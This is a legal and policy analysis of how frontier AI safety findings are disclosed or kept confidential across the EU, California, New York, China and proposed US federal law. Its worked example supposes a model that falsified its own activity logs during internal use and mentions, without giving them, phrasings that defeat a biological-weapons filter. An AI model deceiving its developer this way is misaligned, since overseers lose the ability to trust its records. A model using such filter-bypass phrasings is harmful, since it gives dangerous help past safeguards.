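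The rules treat parts of a finding differently. "Technology" means information needed for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. An average score in the biological test is not technology, but working code for breaking into computers might be, as might a model's corrected protocol for producing a listed pathogen. Whether the developer needs a licence depends on the exact item and the destination.

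Model weights are the most important case because the Commission can demand them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chips for China in April 2025. Without a new rule or such a letter, an American developer can probably send ordinary model weights to Brussels without a licence.

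The regulations generally do not apply to unclassified technology that is available to the public without restrictions, for example on an open website. A developer that has published its test summary in California can therefore send the same summary to the AI Office without a licence. Publishing information may be easier than sharing it with one regulator in confidence.

The export-control exemption for published information is least useful for the findings that most need confidential review. A developer could exempt a pathogen protocol by posting it online, but that would be dangerous. If the developer instead needed an export licence and could not get one, it could not lawfully obey a European Commission order to hand over the protocol.

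The developer might avoid this outcome by offering to let experts query the model through an interface that keeps the weights in the United States. The Commission must ask for access appropriate to the purpose of its evaluation, and this access would be enough to check whether a filter works, though not always to find a hidden capability. The developer would also have to make sure that the model's answers did not contain controlled technology.

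An American developer can also ask the Commission for more time while it applies for a US licence, and the Commission may extend its deadline. If the US government refuses the licence and the Commission still insists on disclosure, the developer risks a European fine. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market as an interim measure if it finds, on first examination, that the developer has broken the AI Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health or another public interest. The risk of losing the European market would give the developer a strong reason to press its own government for a licence.

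### How American courts treat foreign secrecy laws

No court has ruled on a clash between an AI publication duty and a secrecy law. The closest American precedents concern evidence, and the leading one is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987).

In 1980 a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa, injuring the pilot and a passenger. In the resulting lawsuits, the plaintiffs sought documents from the manufacturers, two companies owned by the French state. A French criminal statute prohibited the companies from supplying evidence for foreign proceedings except under treaties and other applicable laws. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs had to follow the procedures of an international convention on evidence.

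The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the convention was optional and that a foreign "blocking statute" does not deprive an American court of the power to order a company to produce evidence. Courts should still consider comity, meaning respect for the laws and interests of other countries. The Court named five relevant factors:

- how important the information is to the case;
- how specific the request is;
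- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or compliance would harm those of the country where the information is.

The Court did not say how much each factor should count. Four of the nine justices objected to this, and Justice Harry Blackmun predicted that trial courts would often do the weighing badly. He would normally have required litigants to try the convention first.

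When security is at stake, US courts may enforce a demand for disclosure even if complying would break another country's law. The US government had demanded that three Chinese banks hand over records that might explain how North Korea finances its nuclear weapons, according to Justia's *In re* (2019). In 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that supplying the records would violate Chinese law but still upheld contempt orders against the banks, JD Supra reports. Each bank faced fines of $50,000 a day, according to Orrick's *Maintaining a U.S. correspondent account can subject a foreign bank's records* (2019). At that rate, a bank would owe $1 million after 20 days, equal to California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

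The same court had once protected a foreign state-owned bank from a similar order. K&L Gates' *DC Circuit Upholds Foreign Banks Contempt for Noncompliance with US Subpoenas* (2019) explains that the earlier investigation concerned money laundering, which the court considered less important than a sanctioned government's access to nuclear weapons. The company's good faith in trying to avoid the conflict can also matter, and the American Law Institute's *DC Circuit Court Cites Foreign Relations 4th* lists it among the considerations in the case.

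In *Aérospatiale*, the Court reasoned that the French manufacturers had chosen to sell aircraft in the United States and should compete there on equal terms with American companies. This argument applies well to AI. The Hangzhou developer has chosen to offer its model in California, and if Chinese secrecy law excused it from publishing test results, it would have an advantage over American rivals that must publish theirs.

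The five *Aérospatiale* factors are harder to apply because they guide judges deciding whether to order disclosure, and SB 53 already requires it. A judge might still use them when setting the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. *Aérospatiale* also concerns procedure in federal courts, while California's Attorney General would probably sue in a state court. A state judge could find the factors persuasive but would not have to follow them.

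Publication also differs from producing evidence because nobody can reverse it, whereas a court can partly protect the foreign government's interest by sealing documents or limiting who reads them. This difference is a reason to give foreign secrecy more weight in a publication case. But a summary reveals much less than a company's files. The Supreme Court contrasted simple questions about who had flown test flights with a demand for every engineering drawing of part of a wing. A duty to report that a model doubled the volunteers' scores is closer to the simple questions.

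### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

Regulators have less experience than courts in balancing foreign secrecy laws, but a long dispute over audits shows what can make a government concede. American securities law requires foreign accounting firms to give regulators their working papers on request. In 2009 China's securities regulator limited American access to these papers, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

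The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the Chinese affiliates of the large accounting firms for documents on nine companies that it suspected of fraud. The affiliates refused, arguing that China's State Secrets Law exposed their auditors to severe criminal penalties, as Ropes & Gray's *US Administrative Law Judge Suspends Chinese Affiliates of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2014) recounts. In January 2014, an SEC judge decided that they had wilfully broken American law. The judge ordered a six-month suspension of the "Big Four" affiliates from practising before the SEC, according to Skadden's *SEC Judge Issues Initial Decision Regarding Chinese Affiliates of the Big Four* (2014).

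The suspension was not final, and the firms and the SEC settled in 2015. Fox Business' *Chinese affiliates of 'Big Four' accounting firms settle with SEC* reported that each of the four paid $500,000. By then the SEC had received many of the papers through the Chinese regulator. This government-to-government route let the firms supply evidence with official approval.

The settlement did not give American inspectors regular access to Chinese audit firms. Congress increased the pressure in 2020 with a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if China obstructed inspections of its auditor for three consecutive years. In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement that let American inspectors choose which audits to examine, read complete working papers, keep information they needed and interview staff. The *Fact Sheet* (2022) from the PCAOB, the American body that inspects auditors,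 lists these terms. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access, and its chair, Erica Williams, credited the leverage Congress had created.

This result came only after more than a decade of obstruction and a threat to the companies' access to American investors. Fines of $500,000 had not been enough. The dispute suggests that California's $1 million penalty would not lead China to change its secrecy rules, especially since SB 53 gives the state no power to take a model off the market. The European Commission has that power, so its position is closer to that of the American regulators.

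The agreement is a weaker precedent for publication, because it gave inspectors but not the public the right to read complete audit papers. China might accept a similar arrangement for officials who wanted to inspect a Chinese model's test records, but still forbid the developer to publish them. AI findings could also be more sensitive than most audit papers, since they may reveal how to build a weapon or attack a power grid.

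### The developer's options

Redaction is usually the easiest option, and it works best for details. A developer with a classified American result can cite federal law, describe the redaction as far as secrecy allows and publish everything else. The Hangzhou developer can't redact a harmless sentence that only Chinese law forbids.

The developer can also ask for permission to disclose. An American company could ask the agency to declassify a one-sentence headline or to waive a contract term, and the Hangzhou developer could ask the Chinese authorities to approve a short summary. In *Aérospatiale*, the lower court pointed out that companies owned by the French state were well placed to obtain a French waiver. A Chinese developer with close links to the state might have a similar advantage. Even a refused request gives a judge evidence of good faith.

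The duty to publish a transparency report begins only at deployment, so a developer can hold back its model while it negotiates. Delay is expensive when rivals release new models every few weeks, and it doesn't postpone incident reports. If a model has caused a death, for example, the reporting deadlines apply even while the developer waits for permission to describe what happened.

Withdrawing from a market is the most drastic choice and may not end every duty. SB 53's definition of deployment is not limited to customers in California, so a San Francisco company could not escape the law by blocking Californian users. The Hangzhou developer has a better chance of escaping it that way if it has no other connection with California. New York's Act also covers models that operate in the state. If the developer has released its weights, customers can keep running their copies in New York after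 it closes its own service, and the developer cannot recall them.

The remaining option is to accept a penalty. For a large developer, a $1 million fine in California is far less serious than losing American customers or having an employee imprisoned in China. But paying the fine does not remove the duty to disclose, and each new model can bring another violation. In New York, the maximum fine rises to $3 million after the first violation. A European fine could reach hundreds of millions of euros, but people who disclosed classified information to avoid it could still go to prison in the United States.

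## Whether a finding can stay confidential after publication elsewhere

A finding that a developer publishes to comply with one government's rules is public everywhere. California requires large developers to post their transparency reports on their own websites, where readers in Brussels can also open them. Once the developer in the biological example reports that its model doubled the volunteers' scores, the headline and the summary are no longer secret, even if European or Chinese officials must keep their own copies confidential.

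Publishing a finding's result elsewhere does not reveal the test questions, the marking scheme or the phrasings that get past the safety filter, so those details can stay confidential. Sometimes, though, readers can work out a missing detail by comparing several documents. Some information also remains legally secret after it becomes public knowledge.

### When publication ends a trade secret

Trade-secret law protects much of the technical detail behind a finding, and its basic test is international. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires member countries to protect information that meets three conditions in the WTO's text:

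- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person who controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

EU Directive 2016/943 repeats these conditions almost word for word. Under the American test, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act revised in 2016, people who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to readily ascertain it "through proper means" (U.S. Code, 2021). China's Supreme People's Court adopted a similar test in 2020 and treats information disclosed in a publication or other media as known to the public.

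None of these tests depends on the country of publication. The people who normally deal with frontier AI findings are mostly researchers at other developers, and they read their rivals' system cards closely. The information in a summary posted to comply with California law therefore stops being a trade secret in Europe and China too. A Chinese court would probably find that specialists could easily learn of a widely reported result, even though Chinese internet filters block some American developers' websites.

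Deleting a web page does not restore the secrecy of a finding that others have already copied from it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court said that posting a secret online does not necessarily destroy it if the posting is obscure, brief or otherwise limited. But the program in that case, which defeated the encryption on DVDs, had already spread so widely that its secrets were probably lost. A developer that accidentally posts an unredacted report and removes it ten minutes later may keep its legal protection, provided that no rival has read it.

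Unpublished details can remain protected even if they consist of familiar parts. TRIPS covers information that is secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". Every item in the biological marking scheme might appear in some textbook, but the scheme can still be secret, even after the average scores are published, if rivals do not know which items the developer chose or how it weighted them.

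The phrasings that defeat the filter have much weaker protection. American and European law both allow people to discover a secret independently, or by testing a product they lawfully have. A user who discovers one of the phrasings by accident has not misappropriated a trade secret, but may have broken the developer's terms of service. A phrasing that many users could find in an afternoon is hardly a secret, and its value to criminals is an odd basis for claiming commercial value. The developer would have a better case for withholding the phrasings on public-safety grounds.

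A developer can give a trade secret to an authority in confidence without losing its legal protection. Oxford Law Blogs cites the *RegioJet* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice recognised that national courts can let only a small group see sensitive evidence. The AI Office can therefore hold the marking scheme for years, and the scheme will remain a trade secret everywhere.

European protection has limits, however. Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the trade-secrets directive. Those cases include exercising freedom of expression and revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) also read Article 78's confidentiality as subject to the directive's limits.

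If an employee gives a newspaper proof that the developer lied to customers about its filter, a trade-secret claim against the newspaper would probably fail. But the exception would not entitle an official to publish the phrasings themselves, because it applies only to commercial secrets and Article 78 separately protects public security.

### When a government reveals the secret

The leading American case on government disclosure of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on them. Congress changed the law in 1978 so that the agency could release much of this data to the public, and Monsanto sued.

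The US Supreme Court held that the data were property to the extent that state law protected them as trade secrets. The value of that property lies in the owner's power to keep others out, so the owner loses it once the government tells everyone. Whether the government had to pay depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- **Before October 1972:** the pesticide statute did not promise secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking of property.
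- **From October 1972 to September 1978:** the statute promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosure could be a taking.
- **From October 1978:** Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose the data and submitted them anyway, so disclosure was not a taking.

The Court would not block disclosure even for data from the middle period, and Monsanto had to seek compensation afterwards. The Constitution may therefore require the government to pay for a disclosure, but it does not keep the information secret.

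The case gives AI developers more protection for confidential reports than for published ones. A developer that deploys a model in 2027 knows that it must publish a summary, and California lets it redact trade secrets, so the publication duty takes very little from it. But California has also promised to keep summaries of internal risk confidential. If the state later published the summaries it already held, developers could argue that they had relied on that promise, as Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978.

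Later courts have been less willing to treat a company's choice to sell a product as consent to disclosure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients if this might reduce health risks. Although the law had given tobacco companies fair warning that this could happen, the court found that it would take their trade secrets without compensation.

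In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to ordinary farm produce, observing that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A developer would compare its chatbot to the raisins. That comparison works for a model that drafts emails, but a model that helps novices with biological weapons is much more like the pesticide, especially when the law requires only information about that danger.

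The WTO's TRIPS agreement would not help the developer much. It requires governments to protect test data that companies submit for approval of new medicines and farm chemicals, except where disclosure is necessary to protect the public. It has no similar rule for data about AI models.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Elon Musk's company xAI is using the *Monsanto* argument against a different California statute, AB 2013. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as where the data came from and whether they include copyrighted material. AB 2013 does not require developers to publish dangerous-capability tests or incidents and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

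xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. The next day it posted a short summary of its own, which it described as revealing no trade secrets.

On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on abstractions and hypotheticals. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its data-cleaning methods distinctive. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the free-speech claim would succeed, but this was not enough to block the law.

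xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime. OpenAI's version groups its data into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, which suggests that a developer can comply without giving rivals much to copy.

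The property claim poses little threat to SB 53, because the law lets developers redact trade secrets. The free-speech claim matters more. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against the suit, expects the courts to side with California.

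Much depends on whether the appeals court treats the required summaries as commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably qualified because training-data summaries help customers compare products. That reasoning applies less well to a summary of biological risk, which can help customers choose a model but mainly informs people the model could harm, most of whom will never buy it.

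Bernal also distinguished a duty to inform the public directly from a duty to report to the government. If the Ninth Circuit makes duties to inform the public much harder to defend, states may require more confidential reports and fewer public ones.

### Secrecy that survives publication

Publication ends a trade secret because trade-secret law protects only information that is actually secret. Under Executive Order 13526, however, an unauthorised disclosure of classified information does not automatically declassify the same information in government files. If an American laboratory's secret report concludes that a developer's model doubled novices' scores, the report stays classified after the developer publishes the same conclusion from its own test. An employee with a security clearance who worked on both tests can discuss the developer's result but cannot confirm that the government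 found the same thing.

In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the US Supreme Court explained why official confirmation matters to governments even when information is already public. The European Court of Human Rights had found in 2014 that the CIA held Abu Zubaydah, a terrorism suspect, at a secret site in Poland. Zubaydah then asked an American court to order two former CIA contractors to testify about it. The US government invoked the state-secrets privilege, although the location was by then widely known, and the Supreme Court upheld its claim. The Supreme Court reasoned that confirmation by the contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA and could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services.

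A finding about AI could raise the same problem. Outsiders may strongly suspect that a particular model can disable a military network, but an insider's confirmation would remove an adversary's remaining doubt.

Governments have less reason to silence people who repeat what is already public. In 1987 Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer, published the memoir *Spycatcher* in the United States while the British government was trying to stop newspapers at home from reporting its contents. Britain's highest court refused in 1988 to impose a permanent ban on the newspapers' reporting, because anyone could obtain the book. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Britain had violated the newspapers' freedom of expression by keeping temporary bans in place after the American publication. Most of the British judges thought Wright still owed the government a duty of confidence.

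That distinction between insiders and everyone else also makes sense for the European AI Office. EU officials owe a duty of professional secrecy even after they leave their posts. In *Baumeister* (2018), a case about financial supervision, the Court of Justice held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is non-public and its release is likely to harm a protected interest. On that reasoning, an AI Office official may repeat scores that the developer has published, but may not reveal whether the confidential Model Report contains a worse result, because that is not public.

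In California, too, SB 53 exempts a critical safety incident report from public-records requests even if the developer has already described the incident in a blog post. An agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the right to refuse others, but a developer cannot give up that right on the agency's behalf. Journalists would therefore be unable to check the blog post against the report.

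China's State Secrets Law requires authorities to declassify information promptly if disclosure would no longer harm national security or interests. Publication abroad does not automatically declassify it. If an American newspaper reported a classified Chinese test result, an engineer at the laboratory who reposted the article with the comment "this is accurate" could commit an offence, even if millions of people had already read it.

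### Working out what a developer left out

Harmless pieces of information published separately can together reveal something that none reveals alone. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital records from which Massachusetts had removed patients' names. She matched the dates of birth, sex and postal codes with a public voter list and identified the governor's medical record.

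Safety documents can leak information in the same way. Suppose that the biological task has eight steps and that two teams at the developer prepare its public documents separately:

1. The Californian report gives the average scores as 44 with the model and 22 without it, a gain of 22 points. It redacts which step accounts for most of the gain.
2. The European summary leaves out the total but reassures readers that the model made little difference at steps one to five, seven and eight, which together account for a gain of 6 points.
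3. A reader subtracts 6 from 22 and learns that step six accounts for the other 16 points.

Each team could defend its own document, but together the documents reveal what the Californian team redacted. They don't show how the model helped at step six, but an attacker would know which part of the task to ask it about.

The redaction labels that California and New York require can make it easier to compare versions published in different jurisdictions. For example, the Californian report might contain the note "redacted: how testers found the phrasings; public safety", while the European summary, edited by someone else, still includes the redacted sentence. Few readers would notice that sentence in a 200-page document, but anyone who had seen the Californian note would know what to look for.

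Historians already use this technique on government records. Researchers at the National Security Archive, a nonprofit in Washington, have compared copies of the same document that officials redacted differently at different times. Developers should expect the same scrutiny, especially because AI models can compare hundreds of pages in minutes.

The labels are still worth keeping, because honest readers can see from them that something is missing and why. A developer can prevent most of the damage by checking each new document against everything it has already published, but it cannot control what others publish. An evaluator's report, a court filing or a regulator's warning may contain the missing number.

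Trade secret protection also depends on how easily others can infer the information. A number that a rival can find by simple subtraction is readily ascertainable and no longer a trade secret, but a court might still protect one that would take specialists months to find.

xAI makes a broader version of this argument in its appeal. Popular AI reports the company's claim that even a partial account of its data sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to reveal. The state has the better argument on the present record. Almost any true statement about a product helps competitors a little, so xAI's reasoning could excuse a developer from nearly every disclosure. A developer that wants to withhold a harmless-looking fact should have to show how a reader could get from that fact to the secret, as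 in the subtraction example.

### Three findings in four places

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer has signed the EU Code and sells the same model in Europe, California, New York and mainland China. It has three findings: the biological test result, a method that still defeats the biological filter, and an incident in which the model falsified its own activity logs during the developer's internal use. The incident hurt nobody and happened outside a test, but it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. No authority has classified any of the findings.

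| Finding | Place | Public | Reported to officials | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological test result | EU | A high-level result, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | All relevant results, scoring methods and sample answers | Sensitive details |
| | California | A summary of the result by deployment | No separate report of the test | Questions, answers and other sensitive details |
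| | New York | Same as California | Same as California, unless the office adds duties | Same as California |
| | China | No duty to publish | Only what the filing covers; the standard requires no such test | Everything, unless the developer publishes it |
| Method that defeats the filter | EU | At most, a general description of the filter and its limits | The filter's known limitations and, on request, more test samples | The method |
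| | California | That some requests get through, if this is part of the summarised results | Usually nothing | The method |
| | New York | Same as California | Same as California, unless the office adds duties | Same as California |
| | China | No duty; the law may forbid publishing the method before a fix | Perhaps the industry ministry, if the method counts as a software vulnerability | The method and probably its existence |
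| Deception in internal use | EU | No specific duty | Perhaps an updated Model Report; no serious-incident report without harm | The incident |
| | California | Anonymised information in an annual report | A critical safety incident report | The developer's name and the full report |
| | New York | Anonymised information in an annual report from 2028 | A critical safety incident report | The developer's name and the full report, unless the office requires publication |
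| | China | No duty | Probably nothing, unless it is also a serious network incident | The incident |

The Californian summary makes the biological result public in all four places. Publication by someone else could reduce the developer's duties, because the American laws do not treat a risk from already public information as catastrophic. The texts from the California Legislature and the New York State Senate apply this exception only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model". If a university posted the correction that the model gives to novices, the developer could argue that this help no longer creates a catastrophic risk. It could not rely on a leaked transcript of the model's own answer, since the source would still be a foundation model. The exception makes sense for textbook knowledge but works badly for a recent leak that few people have noticed,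 because the model could bring the information to millions more.

The method that defeats the filter can stay confidential under all four systems, but it stays secret only until a user finds it independently and posts it. The developer then gains little from official confidentiality and needs to repair the filter quickly. If the method counts as a vulnerability under Chinese rules, the developer's staff in China might still have to avoid repeating it until a fix is available.

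The deception incident is the finding most likely to remain secret everywhere. It could become public if the developer includes it in a risk assessment for its next model, because the transparency report must summarise that assessment and its results. Otherwise, a customer in Paris may rely on the model without knowing that officials in California and New York have a report that it deceived its developer.

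## Letting one report satisfy several governments

A developer that reports an incident to both California and New York sends each state roughly the same four facts. Both states allow a federal report to replace their own, but Congress has not yet created a suitable one, and some members want to replace the state laws themselves. The EU does not accept foreign reports as a substitute for its own.

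### Federal rules that can replace state incident reports

California's substitution clause is in section 22757.13(h) to (j) of SB 53. In the copy published by Counsel Stack, it works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
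2. A developer declares to the office that it will follow the federal standard instead.
3. The state then treats the developer as complying with the section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

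Section 1422(8) to (10) of New York's RAISE Act works in almost the same way, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. But New York still requires a copy of each federal report when the federal authorities receive it. California does not, so its office might never hear about an incident at a developer that had made the declaration. California's annual report would then omit the incident, because the report covers only incidents the office has reviewed.

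Because of the fourth step, a developer could break New York law even if it meets the state's own 72-hour deadline. Suppose New York designates federal guidance with a 48-hour deadline, and a developer that has declared it will follow that guidance reports an incident after 60 hours. The state attorney general could seek a penalty for the late report, even if the federal agency treats its guidance as voluntary.

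The two states might also designate different standards. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours, so the developer might still have to file twice.

Only federal standards qualify, so even a thorough report to the European AI Office cannot replace a state report. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI proposed a broader rule, under which California would treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature accepted only federal standards, and only for incident reporting.

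California's clause covers only "this section". The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to send summaries of internal risk, are in a different section, 22757.12. New York's clause is similarly limited to incident reports. Neither clause would therefore make confidential any document that developers must now publish.

Neither state appears to have designated a standard by early December 2026. New York's Act does not take effect until January, and no federal law specifically requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Federal cybersecurity rules cover some of the same events, but they were written to protect computer networks and might not meet the condition about catastrophic risk.

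### Reusing reports in Europe

A developer can file one Model Report for the whole EU, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models in all 27 member states. Signing the Code of Practice gives the developer a recognised way to show how it complies with the AI Act. But no clause in the Act treats compliance with American or Chinese law as compliance with the Act's duties for these models.

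A developer can still reuse its documents. It is easiest to write the Model Report first, because it is the most detailed, and then cut it down for other governments. In the biological example, the developer could remove the sample answers and the phrasings that defeat the filter, keep the scores, and publish the result as its California transparency report. Working from one document also makes it easier to redact consistently.

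Sending the full Model Report to every authority would be a mistake. SB 53's exemptions from public-records requests do not mention a European Model Report. A developer that sent one to California might have to rely on general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, to keep it confidential.

The EU is also trying to reduce duplicate reporting under its own laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, which the EU's cybersecurity agency would run, for incident reports under several cybersecurity and data-protection laws. The proposal did not include incident reports under the AI Act.

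### Exchanging confidential reports with other countries

Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement that provides adequate protection. The AI Office could then give those regulators a developer's biological test results without making them public.

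No published arrangement clearly covers Model Reports. The AI Office's November 2024 cooperation arrangement with Singapore on AI safety provides for information exchange and joint testing, but a general promise to exchange information does not necessarily guarantee confidentiality. The EU's 2007 security agreement with the United States covers classified information, but an ordinary Model Report is not classified.

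It is also unclear who the American partner would be. Article 78(5) refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but does not regulate developers, and California's Office of Emergency Services is a state agency, not a national one. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the permitted recipients of incident reports, though New York's broader wording might allow them.

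Medicines regulators offer a possible model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts signed their first confidentiality arrangements in 2003. A further commitment in 2017 allowed the FDA to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets, with them. These regulators already had similar powers and decades of experience inspecting factories, but AI authorities are new and their powers differ widely.

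Getting the developer's consent could be faster. Companies seeking approval for an international merger often sign waivers that let European and American officials discuss their confidential documents. An AI developer might do the same to avoid repeating a test. An exchange would be most useful when officials suspected that the developer had told them different things, but the developer would then have less reason to agree.

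### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace the state reports by passing a law that overrides, or preempts, state law. The president can't do this by executive order alone. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, instead told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

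The order also asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission's authority over AI models is doubtful because Congress gave it power over communications. The order itself did not suspend any publication duty or change who may see a confidential report.

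Federal pressure can still change a state law before any court rules. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

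#### The June draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal requirements for transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have barred certain state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this provision could preempt all three state frontier AI laws.

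The public would probably still have received much of the information that state laws now require to be disclosed. IAPP's *A view from DC* found the draft's scope remarkably similar to that of the state frameworks. But state offices would have lost their own right to receive confidential reports while the bar lasted.

People who wanted stronger rules opposed the draft. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats were divided between compromise and much broader regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

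#### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption has no three-year limit, so it would last unless Congress changed it. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
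| Model released confidentially to selected customers | Developer publishes a transparency report by deployment | Developer may delay publication for security reasons if the Under Secretary gets the report |
| Redactions | Must be "necessary" for one of five purposes | Similar purposes, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms"; the word "necessary" does not appear |
| Full text of a redacted document | Developer keeps it | Under Secretary also gets it |
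| Theft of model weights without injury | No report | Confidential report within 72 hours |
| Ban on misleading statements | Covers statements about catastrophic risk in any setting | Covers knowing misstatements in transparency reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day, all frontier developers |

The bill would give federal officials more information but could give the public less. If the forty banks testing their systems with a hacking model had signed a confidentiality agreement, the model's developer could withhold the transparency report until a wider release. That might keep criminals from learning about the model before the banks had repaired their systems, but it would also delay warnings to other businesses.

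The new ground for redaction could cover much of what a developer says about its safeguards. In the biological example, the developer might redact the filter's 97% success rate as information about a risk-prevention mechanism. The Under Secretary would still see the figure and could challenge a weak justification, which California officials cannot routinely do.

Sending the full text to Washington could create a new conflict for the developer in Hangzhou. It can now redact a Chinese military laboratory's test questions from its Californian report on public-safety grounds without showing them to any American official. Under the bill, it would have to send them to the Commerce Department. If Chinese authorities had classified the questions, American law would then require the developer to disclose details of the finding that Chinese law forbade it to disclose.

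The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk, so one federal filing could reach many governments. The reporting section has no express exemption from public-records laws, so confidentiality would depend on existing exemptions and the Under Secretary's rules for secure transmission. Journalists could find it easiest to request the report from a state with weak exemptions.

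#### What the preemption clause would leave in force

Section 9 prevents states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. If a state argued that its existing duties are not new, the summary would be strong evidence to the contrary.

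The bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so California could still use consumer protection law against a developer that lied to customers about its filter. SB 53's protection for employees might also survive, because Section 9 concerns disclosures by developers, not by their staff.

The bill's timetable would leave a gap between state and federal duties. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would not have to publish a federal framework for another year, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. Transparency reports would be due immediately but would have to cover only risk assessments made under a framework. Congress could close the gap by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

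#### The position in December 2026

The state laws remain in force. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, but the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

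On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than federal law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump could still veto a bill if his administration thought it preserved too much state law.

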